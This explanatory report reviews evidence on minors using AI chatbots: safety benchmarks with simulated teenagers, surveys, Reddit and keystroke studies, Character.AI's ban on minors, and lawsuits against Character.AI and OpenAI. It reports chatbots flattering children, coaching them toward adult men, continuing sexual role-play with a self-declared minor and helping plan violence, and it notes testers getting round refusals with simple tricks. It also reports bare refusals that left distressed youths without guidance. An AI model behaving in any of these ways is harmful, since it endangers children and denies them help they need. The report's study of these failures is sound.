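KORA has tested apps as well as models. In its *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, 47% of 1,144 conversations with 11 popular apps earned a failing grade. A language model played children aged 10 to 12 and teenagers aged 13 to 17. The best app got a B. Seven of the 11 coached a child on getting closer to a man in his twenties, and ten accepted a child's full name, home address and school routine without cautioning the child. Meta AI gave a teenager with anorexia the number of a helpline that had closed in 2023. Apps that flattered the child least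 tended to be the safest, and school apps did better than companions and assistants.

KORA's set-up matches underage use of adult-only chatbots fairly closely. It tested each app in its default mode and created a child's profile only if sign-up required one, so in many cases the app had no more evidence that the user was a child than it would have with a real child it had failed to identify. Character.AI promised a simulated lonely 10-year-old a secret bond that would never end. The company had already closed open-ended chat to minors by then, so either the simulated child had reached the adult product or the teen version was behaving badly.

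The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning nonprofit, has run the best-publicised tests. Its 2025 report *Fake Friend* found that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical information to researchers posing as teenagers. In March 2026, CCDH and CNN published a test of ten chatbots, including Replika and Character.AI, that used accounts for supposed 13-year-olds. Eight of the ten helped plan violent attacks, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Replika doesn't admit 13-year-olds, so the testers presumably had to give it an older age.

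CCDH tested ChatGPT again in November 2026. It judged 41% of the replies to simulated children harmful, and 82% when testers used simple tricks to get round refusals, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). ChatGPT also almost always failed to alert parents when a child seemed to be in crisis, although OpenAI had promised such alerts. Whether an alert was sent needs little interpretation, but the percentages depend heavily on what CCDH chose to ask and what it counted as harmful. CCDH also says its research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI.

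SAFE-Teen's 43.3%, KORA's 47% and CCDH's 41% can't be compared directly, because SAFE-Teen counted criteria across all the versions of a scenario, KORA counted conversations and CCDH counted single replies. All three also chose risky situations on purpose, so none of the figures estimates how often a real teenager's conversation goes wrong.

### How far to trust the simulations

In 12 ratings, clinicians who work with troubled adolescents judged the messages GPT-5.6 Terra wrote as SAFE-Teen's simulated teenager "very realistic" seven times and "mostly realistic" five times. The clinicians' experience gives these ratings some weight, but no adolescent checked the messages. *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) points out that simulated children in some other benchmarks are less realistic and write like adults trying to trick a chatbot. If real teenagers are vaguer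 than simulated ones or quicker to drop a subject, models may miss more of their hints than the tests suggest, but give way to pressure less often.

Conversations of 20 exchanges also can't show what happens after months of use. The scenario gave the 14-year-old in the "I love you" conversation a ten-month history, but the chatbot had no memory of it. A companion app with a long memory might respond quite differently.

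The judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, is another source of error. Ten clinicians reviewed 30 SAFE-Teen conversations, three to each conversation, and the judge matched the majority on 91% of their decisions. But most of those decisions were only about whether a criterion applied, and usually it plainly didn't. Grading the reply when a criterion does apply is harder. On the 58 such decisions that could be compared, agreement was 0.66 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Statisticians often treat 0.67 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

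A low figure partly reflects the difficulty of the question. The clinicians' agreement with one another was only 0.55 across all the decisions. Some thought a chatbot should ask about suicide early, while others worried about raising the subject unnecessarily. A difference of two or three points between models in SAFE-Teen therefore means very little, but the drop from 54% to 15% on emotional dependence is far too large to come from judging errors. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also graded its own conversations, a problem that the youth wellbeing benchmark apgard avoids by always using a different model as the judge.

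SAFE-Teen tested models through their APIs, the connections that developers use to build products. Apps add the company's hidden instructions, content filters, memory and crisis panels. These can make the product safer than the bare model, as Claude's 988 panel probably does, or less safe. For example, the maker of a romantic companion may instruct the model to be affectionate and stay in character, which a test of the bare model would miss. KORA's app tests avoid this weakness, but they include only four conversations per risk for each app, too few to measure any single risk precisely.

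Critics have also questioned the many benchmarks that count a refusal as a safe answer. MinorBench, a set of 299 prompts from 2025, tests whether models refuse questions that its makers consider unsuitable for children. One prompt asks what happens if someone drinks too much alcohol at a party, which Cha and colleagues consider a perfectly reasonable question for a young person. They interviewed 19 social workers, therapists and other practitioners, and showed them chatbot replies to young people in trouble. The practitioners regarded a bare refusal as a missed chance to help. One said that a child who already feels alone may learn from it that asking for support is pointless.

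The tests also found harm in replies that contained nothing forbidden. In one example, a simulated 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, and the chatbot gave a list that a content filter would not flag.

The study by Arif and colleagues shows that a high refusal score can hide a lack of adequate guidance. When nothing suggested that the user was a child, 83.8% of the replies to questions about self-harm and mental health refused without giving adequate guidance. A benchmark that rewards refusal would have counted those replies as successes. SAFE-Teen mostly avoids this problem because many of its criteria require the chatbot to do something, such as ask about immediate danger or direct the teenager to help, and a reply that only refuses doesn't meet them. Still, no rubric will satisfy everyone, because practitioners can disagree about the same reply. When one chatbot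 told a child to talk to their mother, one of the practitioners endorsed the advice and another thought it could be very dangerous.

In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (November 2026), Egal and Taskin examined the published definitions in 17 safety taxonomies, which list the harms that filters and benchmarks look for. Of the 144 categories clear enough to classify, 104 described what the model produces and 25 what the user intends. Only 15 concerned the user's own situation, and none covered a child revealing that another person is hurting them. The taxonomies include child abuse as something a model must not depict or assist.

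They then sent each of six consumer chatbots five messages written to resemble the indirect ways children disclose abuse. None of the 30 replies included the kind of open, gentle follow-up question that trained interviewers use. All six chatbots recognised the harm when a child reported a friend's abuse and asked how to keep it secret. The chatbots did much worse when a child asking for homework help mentioned in passing that an adult at home had hurt her.

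The sample of thirty replies is small, but the argument about categories doesn't depend on it. However, at least one current test now measures what Egal and Taskin found missing. SAFE-Teen, which was not among the 17, has a criterion for responding safely when a teenager discloses abuse or grooming. Egal and Taskin's proposal does not include automatic detection, because a system that flagged every "my dad yelled at me" would overwhelm child-protection services, and alerting a parent could put the child in more danger if the parent is the abuser.

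### The adult-only companions that remain untested

SAFE-Teen included no companion apps, and the tests that did include them have covered few of the adult-only ones by name. Replika has had the most attention. Common Sense Media reviewed it in 2025, along with Nomi, and CCDH and CNN tested it, but only on violence. Neither app appears to have had a published test that follows a simulated teenager through many matched conversations, as SAFE-Teen does.

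No published study appears to have tested SpicyChat AI with simulated teenagers, although the app offers sexual role-play and turned up on the phones of monitored American children. Brewster and colleagues excluded pornographic services from their sample, so the products with the most obvious reason to keep minors out are among those with the least evidence about how they respond to them. Safe Space Alliance's *Conversational AI Agent Safety Rating (CAASR) Report 2025* (2025) rated 15 chatbots, including Kindroid and CHAI, and gave none of them full marks. But a general safety grade is weak evidence of how either app would answer a 15-year-old who mentions self-harm. PolyBuzz, another of the biggest companion apps in Apple's store, also seems to lack a test of its own.

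PPC Land reported on an analysis of 4,346 AI companion apps in the Apple and Google stores. On Apple's store, apps rated for ages 17+ made up 49% of the companion listings but received 81% of user ratings, so testing a few dozen large apps would cover most of the use. More than a thousand other apps were rated for ages 4+, many of them with names that suggest romance. The store does not treat those apps as adult-only, so a parent who relied on the age rating would have no reason to object to them.

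## What is known about real teenagers, and what happens when access ends

No published study appears to have followed minors who use an adult-only chatbot to see whether it leaves them better or worse off. Researchers have surveyed teenagers, read their Reddit posts, collected some of their conversations and, in a few cases, followed chatbot users over time, mostly on services that then allowed teenagers. This work shows that many young people talk to chatbots about their problems, that most of them say it helps, and that some become attached enough to neglect sleep and school. It doesn't show how often the chatbot caused the benefit or the harm.

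### What young people report in surveys

McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 for the research organisation RAND in November 2025. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026) reports that 19.2% had used a chatbot for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. That is about 8.2 million people, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), which also reports that a similar share (19.8%) had received professional counselling.

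The figure is probably too high for minors, because the sample includes adults aged 18 to 21, who use chatbots this way the most. In RAND's previous survey, reported in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among Adolescents* (2025), 27 of 433 respondents aged 12 to 14 had sought such advice (6%), compared with 53 of 475 aged 15 to 17 (11%) and 32 of 147 aged 18 to 21 (22%). These percentages are approximate and not weighted to match the population.

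The overall share in the previous survey was 13.1%, so use rose by six percentage points in a year. A change in wording may explain some of the rise, but probably not all of it. The earlier survey asked about feeling "sad, angry, or nervous", and RAND's description of the new one adds "stressed", which many teenagers feel during exams.

Most users (63%) had told nobody that they asked a chatbot for this kind of advice. A parent or doctor can't correct bad advice they never hear about, though the secrecy need not be alarming, since teenagers also keep diaries private. Some young people use a chatbot in addition to other care. Those who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the past six months had nearly twice the odds of using a chatbot this way.

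Of those who sought advice, 92% called it somewhat or very helpful, though the researchers warn that chatbots flatter people, which may raise the rating. In the previous survey, 73 of the 112 users chose "somewhat helpful" and only 31 "very helpful", so the approval was fairly lukewarm. It still deserves some weight, because some teenagers may have no alternative to a mediocre chatbot. AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) notes that four in ten teenagers with a recent major depressive episode report receiving no mental-health services.

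The survey had no question about which chatbot people had used, AJMC reports. Its data therefore can't distinguish a 15-year-old on ChatGPT from one on Replika, or show anything about adult-only systems in particular.

According to Neuroscience News' *Why Young Teens Are Vulnerable to Conversational AI*, a larger survey by Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin asked 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 about bad experiences with chatbots. It found that 47.1% had experienced at least one of 13 risks, which range widely in seriousness. About 32% said a chatbot had asked for personal information that made them uncomfortable, 15% reported messages about self-harm and 13% reported messages about suicide.

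Nobody checked these reports against the conversations, and the respondents decided for themselves what counted as pressure or encouragement. Boys, heterosexual teenagers and 13-year-olds reported the most harm. The researchers considered the result for heterosexual teenagers counterintuitive because earlier studies had found more online risk among LGBTQ+ youth. One possible explanation is that some younger boys ticked alarming answers for fun. Even if half the reports of self-harm messages were jokes or misunderstandings, the rest would still be too many to ignore.

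### What teenagers and parents write on Reddit

Reddit posts give much more detail than a survey, but they come from people who felt strongly enough to write. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) analysed 318 posts from Character.AI's forum by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. They found the posts by searching for words such as "addict" and "obsess", so the study can show how overreliance develops but not how common it is. Many of these teenagers had started with creative play or a wish for support, then lost sleep, fell behind at school and drifted from friends. Some quit and relapsed.

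*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, September 2026) is the broader follow-up. It draws on 3,930 posts about products including Replika and another role-play service, Janitor AI. A language model classified each post by whether its text suggested the writer was probably 13 to 17. In a test on 1,000 posts, about 95% of those it labelled as a teenager's were correctly labelled, although nobody could verify anyone's real age.

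Some of these posts describe specific benefits. One user tried out different pronouns with a chatbot and realised that their assigned gender didn't fit. Another practised romantic conversations and then found the courage to tell a boy they liked him. A Replika user said the chats had helped them work out, in a setting that felt safe, what they did and didn't want from a relationship. If that Replika user was a minor, this is a benefit from off-label use, and the post is among the most direct human evidence on adult-only systems.

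Some users also came to harm. One described giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another had a panic attack when they found the site down. A third told a character that they were underage, and the character continued the sexual role-play.

Parents tend to notice different things than teenagers do. In *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) compared 1,489 posts from general teenage forums with 139 from parenting forums. These forums are not devoted to companion chatbots, so they also attract casual users and sceptics.

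| Share of posts that mention | Teenagers' forums | Parents' forums |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment and dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |

Berkane and colleagues attribute the gaps to what parents can see. Parents can notice hours of use every night, and a sexual message stands out when they read the log, but a complaint about a friend looks like any other chat. This is plausible, but parents are also more likely to post after finding something shocking, and teenagers may not mind the sexual content. The parents' 5% is only about seven posts.

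Parents who described their response mostly restricted use (39%) or supervised it (37%). Only 3% of their posts mentioned using the chatbot with the child. This is a problem for policies that leave the decision to families, because a parent who sees mainly the sexual content may unknowingly remove a source of support.

### Records of real conversations

Maheux's keystroke study used data from the Aura monitoring app to examine what 3,363 American children typed into 88 AI apps between January and September 2025. The team grouped the messages each child sent to one app in one day. A language model then sorted the groups by topic, and a group could have several topics.

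| Topic | Share of days of use | Share of children, at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Homework, questions and other practical tasks | 62% | 83% |
| Violence, including in fiction | 15% | 21% |
| Sexual role-play | 15% | 16% |
| Romantic role-play | 8% | 15% |
| Friendly conversation | 6% | 25% |
| Support with sadness, anxiety or loneliness | 3% | 12% |

Emotional support is rarer in the keystroke study than in the surveys. In Hinduja and Patchin's survey, 49% of teenage chatbot users said they had used one for emotional or mental-health support, four times the share in the keystroke study. The survey asked about any past use, while half the children in the keystroke study used AI apps on four days or fewer. The researchers also suggest that some children may deal with distress through role-play instead of asking for help, which the coding would miss.

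Sexual role-play was more common among the younger children, appearing on 11% to 19% of days of use among under-12s. At ages 16 and 17, sexual and romantic role-play each appeared on no more than 8% of days. Monitored children are not typical, so the gap could be smaller among children in general. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that underage use of romantic chatbots is mainly by 17-year-olds.

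The study recorded only the child's side of the conversation and did not measure how the children were doing. It also provides very little evidence on any single adult-only product. Maheux and colleagues list every AI app that had at least ten users among the 6,488 children in the team's earlier data. SpicyChat AI had 17 users, and neither Claude nor Replika is on the list.

Two smaller collections contain both sides of the conversation. For *YouthSafe* (2025), teenagers donated 344 conversations with ChatGPT, Character.AI and other services, with their parents' consent. They chose which conversations to donate, so the ones they would least like an adult to read are probably missing. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) used 253 Character.AI logs from 11 people aged 13 to 21.

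### Benefits measured in purpose-built tools

Researchers have measured benefits to minors more carefully in chatbots designed for health care. *Evidence and Future Directions for Pediatric Health Care Chatbots* reviews nine studies. In one study of 80 British children awaiting a medical procedure, those who used a chatbot to prepare were less anxious beforehand than those who did not. In another, 10,387 American adolescents aged 14 to 18 used a wellbeing chatbot, and their average score on a 100-point wellbeing scale rose from 39 to 54.

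The second result is much weaker evidence than its size suggests, because there was no comparison group. People often look for help when they feel worst and would have improved somewhat without it, and those who felt better may have been more willing to keep answering questions. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* (Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a school chatbot with students aged 10 to 18, also without randomly assigning them to use it.

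These studies support the general idea that a chatbot can help a child, but they don't justify romantic companion apps, whose makers had a different purpose and usually didn't involve clinicians.

### Which comes first, the distress or the chatbot

Several studies find that young people who rely heavily on AI are more distressed than others. For example, *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* surveyed adolescents at a single point in time. Those who had suffered more emotional abuse were more anxious and more dependent on AI.

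At least three explanations fit that result. A girl whose parents belittle her may turn to a chatbot because it never does. Long evenings with the chatbot may instead leave her more isolated and anxious. Or the abuse may cause both the anxiety and the chatbot use, without either affecting the other. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and the paper reports only an association. The difference matters for policy because, in the first case, taking away the chatbot removes a comfort and leaves the abuse in place.

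Some evidence suggests that distress often precedes heavy chatbot use. *I am here for you* (2025) found that chatbots with a warm, personal style appeal most to adolescents who are socially and emotionally vulnerable. Heavy users would therefore look worse off than their classmates even if the chatbots did no harm. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* describes an earlier study that followed people over time, in which mental-health problems predicted later dependence on AI but dependence did not predict later mental-health problems.

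Evidence from Character.AI suggests that chatbot use can also affect users' wellbeing. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 of the platform's users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because those users spent less time with other people. Nearly two-thirds of the original group did not answer the second survey, and they may have fared differently.

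Deciding at random who uses a chatbot avoids confusing the effects of use with its causes. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. Three weeks may be too short for either dependence or real benefit to develop.

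Neither the Character.AI study nor the trial was about teenagers. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes the research on adolescents as mostly one-off surveys, case reports and self-reported data. Aura (2025) has enrolled more than 300 children aged 8 to 17 in a study that combines device records with regular surveys, which could show whether changes in a child's mood come before or after changes in chatbot use. The study won't be large enough to examine most adult-only apps. If SpicyChat AI is as rare in this group as in the earlier data, 300 children would include about one user.

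### Suicide risk

Whether chatbots affect young people's suicide risk is the most serious question about them and among the least studied. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, reviewed research on how general assistants and companions respond when someone discloses suicidal thoughts. All four authors work at Crisis Text Line, a text-message crisis service. They found that studies rely almost entirely on single messages written by researchers, usually without young people in mind. No study has followed young people over time to see whether chatbot use changes their suicide risk, their willingness to seek help or the treatment they receive.

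The review also casts doubt on a common measure of safety. In many tests, a chatbot gets credit for supplying a crisis line's number, but no research shows whether young people use it. In one study of adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis, the chatbots referred them to crisis lines, but none reported contacting one, and some found the referral distressing.

The benefits of human help are only partly established. Text-based crisis services reduce distress in the short term, and young people say they find them helpful, but there isn't enough evidence that they reduce suicidal thoughts. It would be unfair to hold chatbots to a standard of proof that human services can't meet, although those services are designed for the task and staffed by trained people.

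Zuromski and colleagues propose four lines of research:

- asking young people how they use chatbots when distressed and what they find helpful;
- testing whether chatbots recognise risk in the way young people express it, which is often indirect and spread over many messages;
- following young users over time to measure what happens to them;
- finding better ways to connect those at risk with crisis services and trusted adults.

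The third would do the most to settle the argument over exclusion, and it is also the slowest.

Press reports can't supply the missing evidence. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises a study of 36 cases reported in the media, in which adolescents had a disproportionate share of the severe outcomes. Such cases, like the deaths alleged in lawsuits, are a good reason to investigate. But journalists are more likely to cover a teenager's death than a middle-aged man's, and nobody knows how many similar teenagers used the same chatbots without harm.

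### When Character.AI closed its chats to minors

In November 2025, Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s. This created a promising natural experiment, because the change affected some people and not others, and researchers can compare the two groups without having arranged the change themselves.

From late October, the company limited minors to two hours of chat a day and said it would lower the limit until the cut-off on 25 November. Jones reported in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* that some of the heaviest young users got a few extra weeks of hour-long chats with characters they already knew. Minors could still read their old conversations and generate images, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*.

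The main replacement was Stories, where users pick a path through a structured adventure with the characters (Roth, 2025, *Character.AI launches Stories for teens after banning them from chats*). A teenager who came for entertainment might accept that, but one who came to talk about a bad day at school would not get much from it.

The September study by Namvarpour and colleagues includes posts about age restrictions, but it covers several services, so some of these posts may not be about Character.AI. Some users accepted that minors need protection and asked for sensible limits and a block on sexual material, but wanted everything else left in place. One wrote that the app had helped them manage their mental health and that they had lost access because they were still a minor. Another stopped using the service when asked for a face check because they feared being hacked or identified.

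Other teenagers may have welcomed the ban. In the 318 posts about overreliance, all written before the ban, frustration with the platform's restrictions was one reason users stopped, along with recognising the harm and getting more involved in life offline. Losing access could help a teenager who has tried to quit and relapsed. The same restriction probably hurts some users and helps others, but nobody has counted how many are in either group.

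It isn't clear how far use fell, either. Dataconomy's *Character AI is closing the door on under 18 users* (2025) reported that the number of under-18s had already dropped noticeably after the company's earlier safety measures, so a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to the ban a decline that began before it. Jones cites estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb that the site had about 184 million visits a month before the ban, but Similarweb doesn't report under-18s separately.

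Some users moved to other services. For The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026), reporters interviewed four developers of small companion sites, several of whom had recruited Character.AI users on Reddit. One said he was "totally trying to capitalise" on the departures and estimated that his core users were roughly 16 to 25 years old. Another said his site had reached 100,000 users and that most chats were romantic or sexual. He said the users seemed young, but he had collected no data on their ages.

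These sites look worse for a teenager than the one she left. The Bureau found that many companion platforms only require users to tick a box as proof of age. Two of the developers said they could read users' private conversations, and one of them ran a site that advertised encryption it did not have.

This confirms the fear that exclusion drives some teenagers to less careful companies, but it doesn't show how many. Developers looking for customers have a reason to exaggerate, and the teenagers who moved are easier to find because those who stopped don't post on Reddit asking for alternatives.

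Researchers could still learn a lot from the change, because it treated very similar users differently. A user who turned 18 a week before the cut-off kept open-ended chat, while one who turned 18 three months after it lost access for those months. Comparing the sleep, mood and friendships of several hundred people on either side of the cut-off would come close to a randomised trial, although teenagers who got past the age check would make the result less clear. No such comparison appears to have been published.

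### What other age restrictions suggest

Pornography laws offer an earlier example of how people respond when a site starts checking ages. In Louisiana and other US states, some users hid their location with a virtual private network (VPN) and others moved to sites that ignored the law, according to Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025). Sites that did not comply with the United Kingdom's law gained many British visitors in the first month of enforcement.

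The lesson about VPNs applies only partly to chatbots. A VPN gets around a local rule, such as New York's new law, but Character.AI and Claude exclude minors under their own policies, so appearing to be in another state wouldn't help. The traffic figures also include adults who didn't want to show their passport to a pornography site, and these adults may well be the majority.

The move to non-compliant sites is more relevant, since the Bureau found the same thing happening with companion chatbots. Tech Policy Press adds that minors could turn to free models they can run on their own computers, where no company can check anything. But a companion is harder to replace than a pornography site because it has a history with its user. One user in the September study said that a character rebuilt on another service would not feel like the same companion. That may keep some teenagers from moving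 and make others try harder to get back in.

Australia's social media ban shows that a restriction can fail to keep most underage users off and that its effect is hard to measure. Spichak's *How Social Media and Chatbot Bans Could Backfire* reports a study of more than 400 adolescents in which about 85% of underage users had stayed on social media, compared with 70% in the regulator's figures. A Stanford team is evaluating the ban over two years. Amanda Third, a critic of the ban who advises the project, says the team thinks a significant effect on young people's mental health is very unlikely to appear in that time. If none does, it will be hard to know whether social media was never the problem or too few teenagers left it.

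### Where the evidence is missing

In the table, "None" marks an empty cell, where no published study appears to exist.

| Question | Surveys, posts and interviews | Records of real use | Studies over time and trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many minors seek emotional support from chatbots? | 19.2% of 12- to 21-year-olds, adults included (McBain and colleagues) | 12% of monitored children who used AI apps (Maheux) | Two RAND surveys a year apart, with slightly different wording |
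| Does it help them? | 92% of users aged 12 to 21 call the advice helpful (RAND); 27% of teenagers' posts mention support (Berkane and colleagues) | **None** | Purpose-built health tools only |
| Do companion chatbots harm minors' wellbeing? | Accounts of lost sleep, schoolwork and friendships (Namvarpour and colleagues) | Topics of conversation, but no measure of wellbeing | **None** |
| Do chatbots change young people's suicide risk? | Press-reported cases only | **None** | **None** (Zuromski and colleagues) |
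| What happens to minors who lose access? | Reddit posts and developers' accounts (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism) | **None** | **None** |
| How do minors fare on adult-only systems? | A few posts by users who were probably minors | A handful of users, with only the child's side recorded | **None** |

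## What lawsuits and incident reports show

Lawsuits have revealed details about teenagers and chatbots that researchers have rarely been able to collect, including months of one boy's conversations with ChatGPT. But none of the best-known cases concerns a chatbot that barred all minors. Most of the teenagers in them were using services that allowed users their age, so the cases are only indirect evidence about minors' use of adult-only chatbots. No court appears to have decided whether a company can avoid liability because a minor broke its age rule.

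| Case | User | Age rule at the time | Adult-only access? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, October 2024 | Boy of 14 | 13 and over | No | Settled, dismissed October 2026 |
| Two Texas families against Character.AI and Google, December 2024 | Boy of 17, girl of 11 | 13 and over | No, but the girl was under the minimum age | Settled 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI*, August 2025 | Boy of 16 | 13 and over, with a parent's permission under 18 | No | Pending |
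| *Habib v. OpenAI*, October 2026 | Boy of 15 | As in *Raine* | No | Pending |
| Kentucky against Character.AI, January 2026 | Minors in general | 13 and over, but 18 for open-ended chat from November 2025 | Partly | No judgment reported |
| Nine states against OpenAI, June and October 2026 | Minors and adults | As in *Raine* | No | Pending |

### The families' cases

Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she told a Senate subcommittee that a chatbot had engaged in sexual role-play with him, presented itself as his romantic partner and falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. She said that when he confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him to talk to a human, and that the app had no way to alert an adult. She also said the company had marketed the app as safe for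 children aged 12 and over.

In her complaint, she faults Character.AI for not verifying ages. An accurate check would still have let Sewell in, since the service accepted 14-year-olds. A check could have helped only if the company had offered him a safer version, and Character.AI introduced a separate model for under-18s only after she sued.

Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025 the judge rejected that argument and let most of the claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim, so the ruling did not establish that the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death. Tech Justice Law, which represents Garcia, says the judge also accepted that she had adequately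 alleged that Google knew of the product's dangers. Knowing about those dangers is different from knowing a particular user's age.

The Texas case concerned a 17-year-old boy and an 11-year-old girl who had started using Character.AI at nine. According to Futurism, the families alleged that its characters had sexually and emotionally abused the children and encouraged self-harm and violence. Of the children in the private suits, the girl came closest to being an off-label user, because she was below the service's minimum age. But Character.AI was open to teenagers, so her situation differs from that of a 16-year-old on an adult-only service such as Replika.

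Character.AI settled these and several other families' cases in 2026, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026). Dupré wrote in December that the amount was undisclosed. No court had ruled on whether the girl's age weakened her family's claim.

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and acted as his "suicide coach". He began by asking it for homework help and within months was spending four hours a day discussing depression and suicide, according to *ChatGPT will see you now* (2025), an Advocate Magazine article for plaintiffs' lawyers that draws on the parents' complaint.

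It isn't clear whether Adam's account showed his real age. OpenAI had not yet introduced age prediction or a teen version of ChatGPT, so knowing that he was 16 might have changed little. According to the complaint, OpenAI's own tracking counted 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. If those counts are right, the company could have known he was in danger without knowing his age. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's moderation software rated the last photograph he uploaded as 0% for self-harm risk.

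The Raines asked for mandatory age verification, parental consent for minors, and an automatic end to any conversation about methods of suicide or self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). OpenAI denies responsibility. It says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted selectively from chats that needed more context, and that the company's response includes "difficult facts" about Adam's mental health and circumstances.

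In February 2026 a judge granted a request to coordinate *Raine* with 11 other ChatGPT cases from around California. OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) also halted any further challenges to the complaints until a new judge took over. Courts often first rule on a company's legal defences when they decide such challenges.

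More cases have followed. In October 2026, the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old ChatGPT user, sued over his son's death by suicide. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, led Mathias into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, expects the case to join the coordinated proceeding. Mathias's father also questions why OpenAI's age rule lets 15-year-olds talk to ChatGPT at all.

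### The state attorneys general

Kentucky sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026. It was the first state action against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) alleges in the complaint that the product encourages suicide, self-injury and isolation, and exposes minors to sexual conduct, violence and drug use. The state also alleges that the service lacked meaningful age verification and effective filters, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz.

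Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI is the state case most relevant to adult-only access. By the time Kentucky sued, the company had closed open-ended chat to minors, so weak age checks would have left some teenagers in a product meant for adults. In a statement quoted by Giella, the company described that restriction as more conservative than its competitors' policies. But the allegations also cover the years when teenagers were allowed, and a judgment for Kentucky might rest entirely on that period. The company's bankruptcy probably won't stop the case, since states can usually keep enforcing their laws against a bankrupt company, although collecting money is harder.

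Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. The October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when they were harmful, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states say the misleading assurances included the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent and without taking suitable steps to find out which users were children. The Florida Attorney General alleges that minors have become addicted to a tool that collects their data "with no parental oversight".

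A state would have to change the argument against age ratings before using it against an adult-only company, because an 18+ label doesn't tell parents that a product is safe for a 14-year-old. The state could instead argue that the label implies the company keeps minors out, and that this is misleading if the only barrier is a typed birth date. None of the suits described here makes that argument about a product closed to all minors.

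OpenAI has asked people to wait for the evidence. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), written before the state suits, it said that initial filings often leave out many of the relevant circumstances. That caution is reasonable for both complaints and a company's first reply.

### Whether breaking the terms protects the company

The families rely mainly on three legal theories, which Public Knowledge describes in its account of *Raine* and *Garcia*:

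- Design defect means that the product's design made it unreasonably dangerous.
- Failure to warn means that the company knew of a risk and did not tell users or their parents.
- Negligence means that the harm was foreseeable and the company did not take reasonable care to prevent it, for example by testing the product properly.

The *First Amended Complaint* in *Raine* brings the first two claims under both negligence and strict liability. Under strict liability, the family does not have to prove that the company was careless.

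OpenAI used its terms of use as a defence in its November 2025 response. It said Adam was not supposed to use ChatGPT without a parent's permission, Gizmodo reported. It also cited its usage policies, which the terms require users to follow and which prohibit using ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm", according to PC Gamer. It argued that any harm therefore resulted at least partly from Adam's own "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted by Futurism. It also argued that he had had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT.

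The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Advocate Magazine sets out the broader argument that such harm was foreseeable. Surveys had already found that most teenagers used AI companions, many of them for emotional support, and OpenAI had acknowledged that ChatGPT could fail people in sensitive situations. On this view, distressed teenagers are ordinary users of chatbots, and OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT with them in mind.

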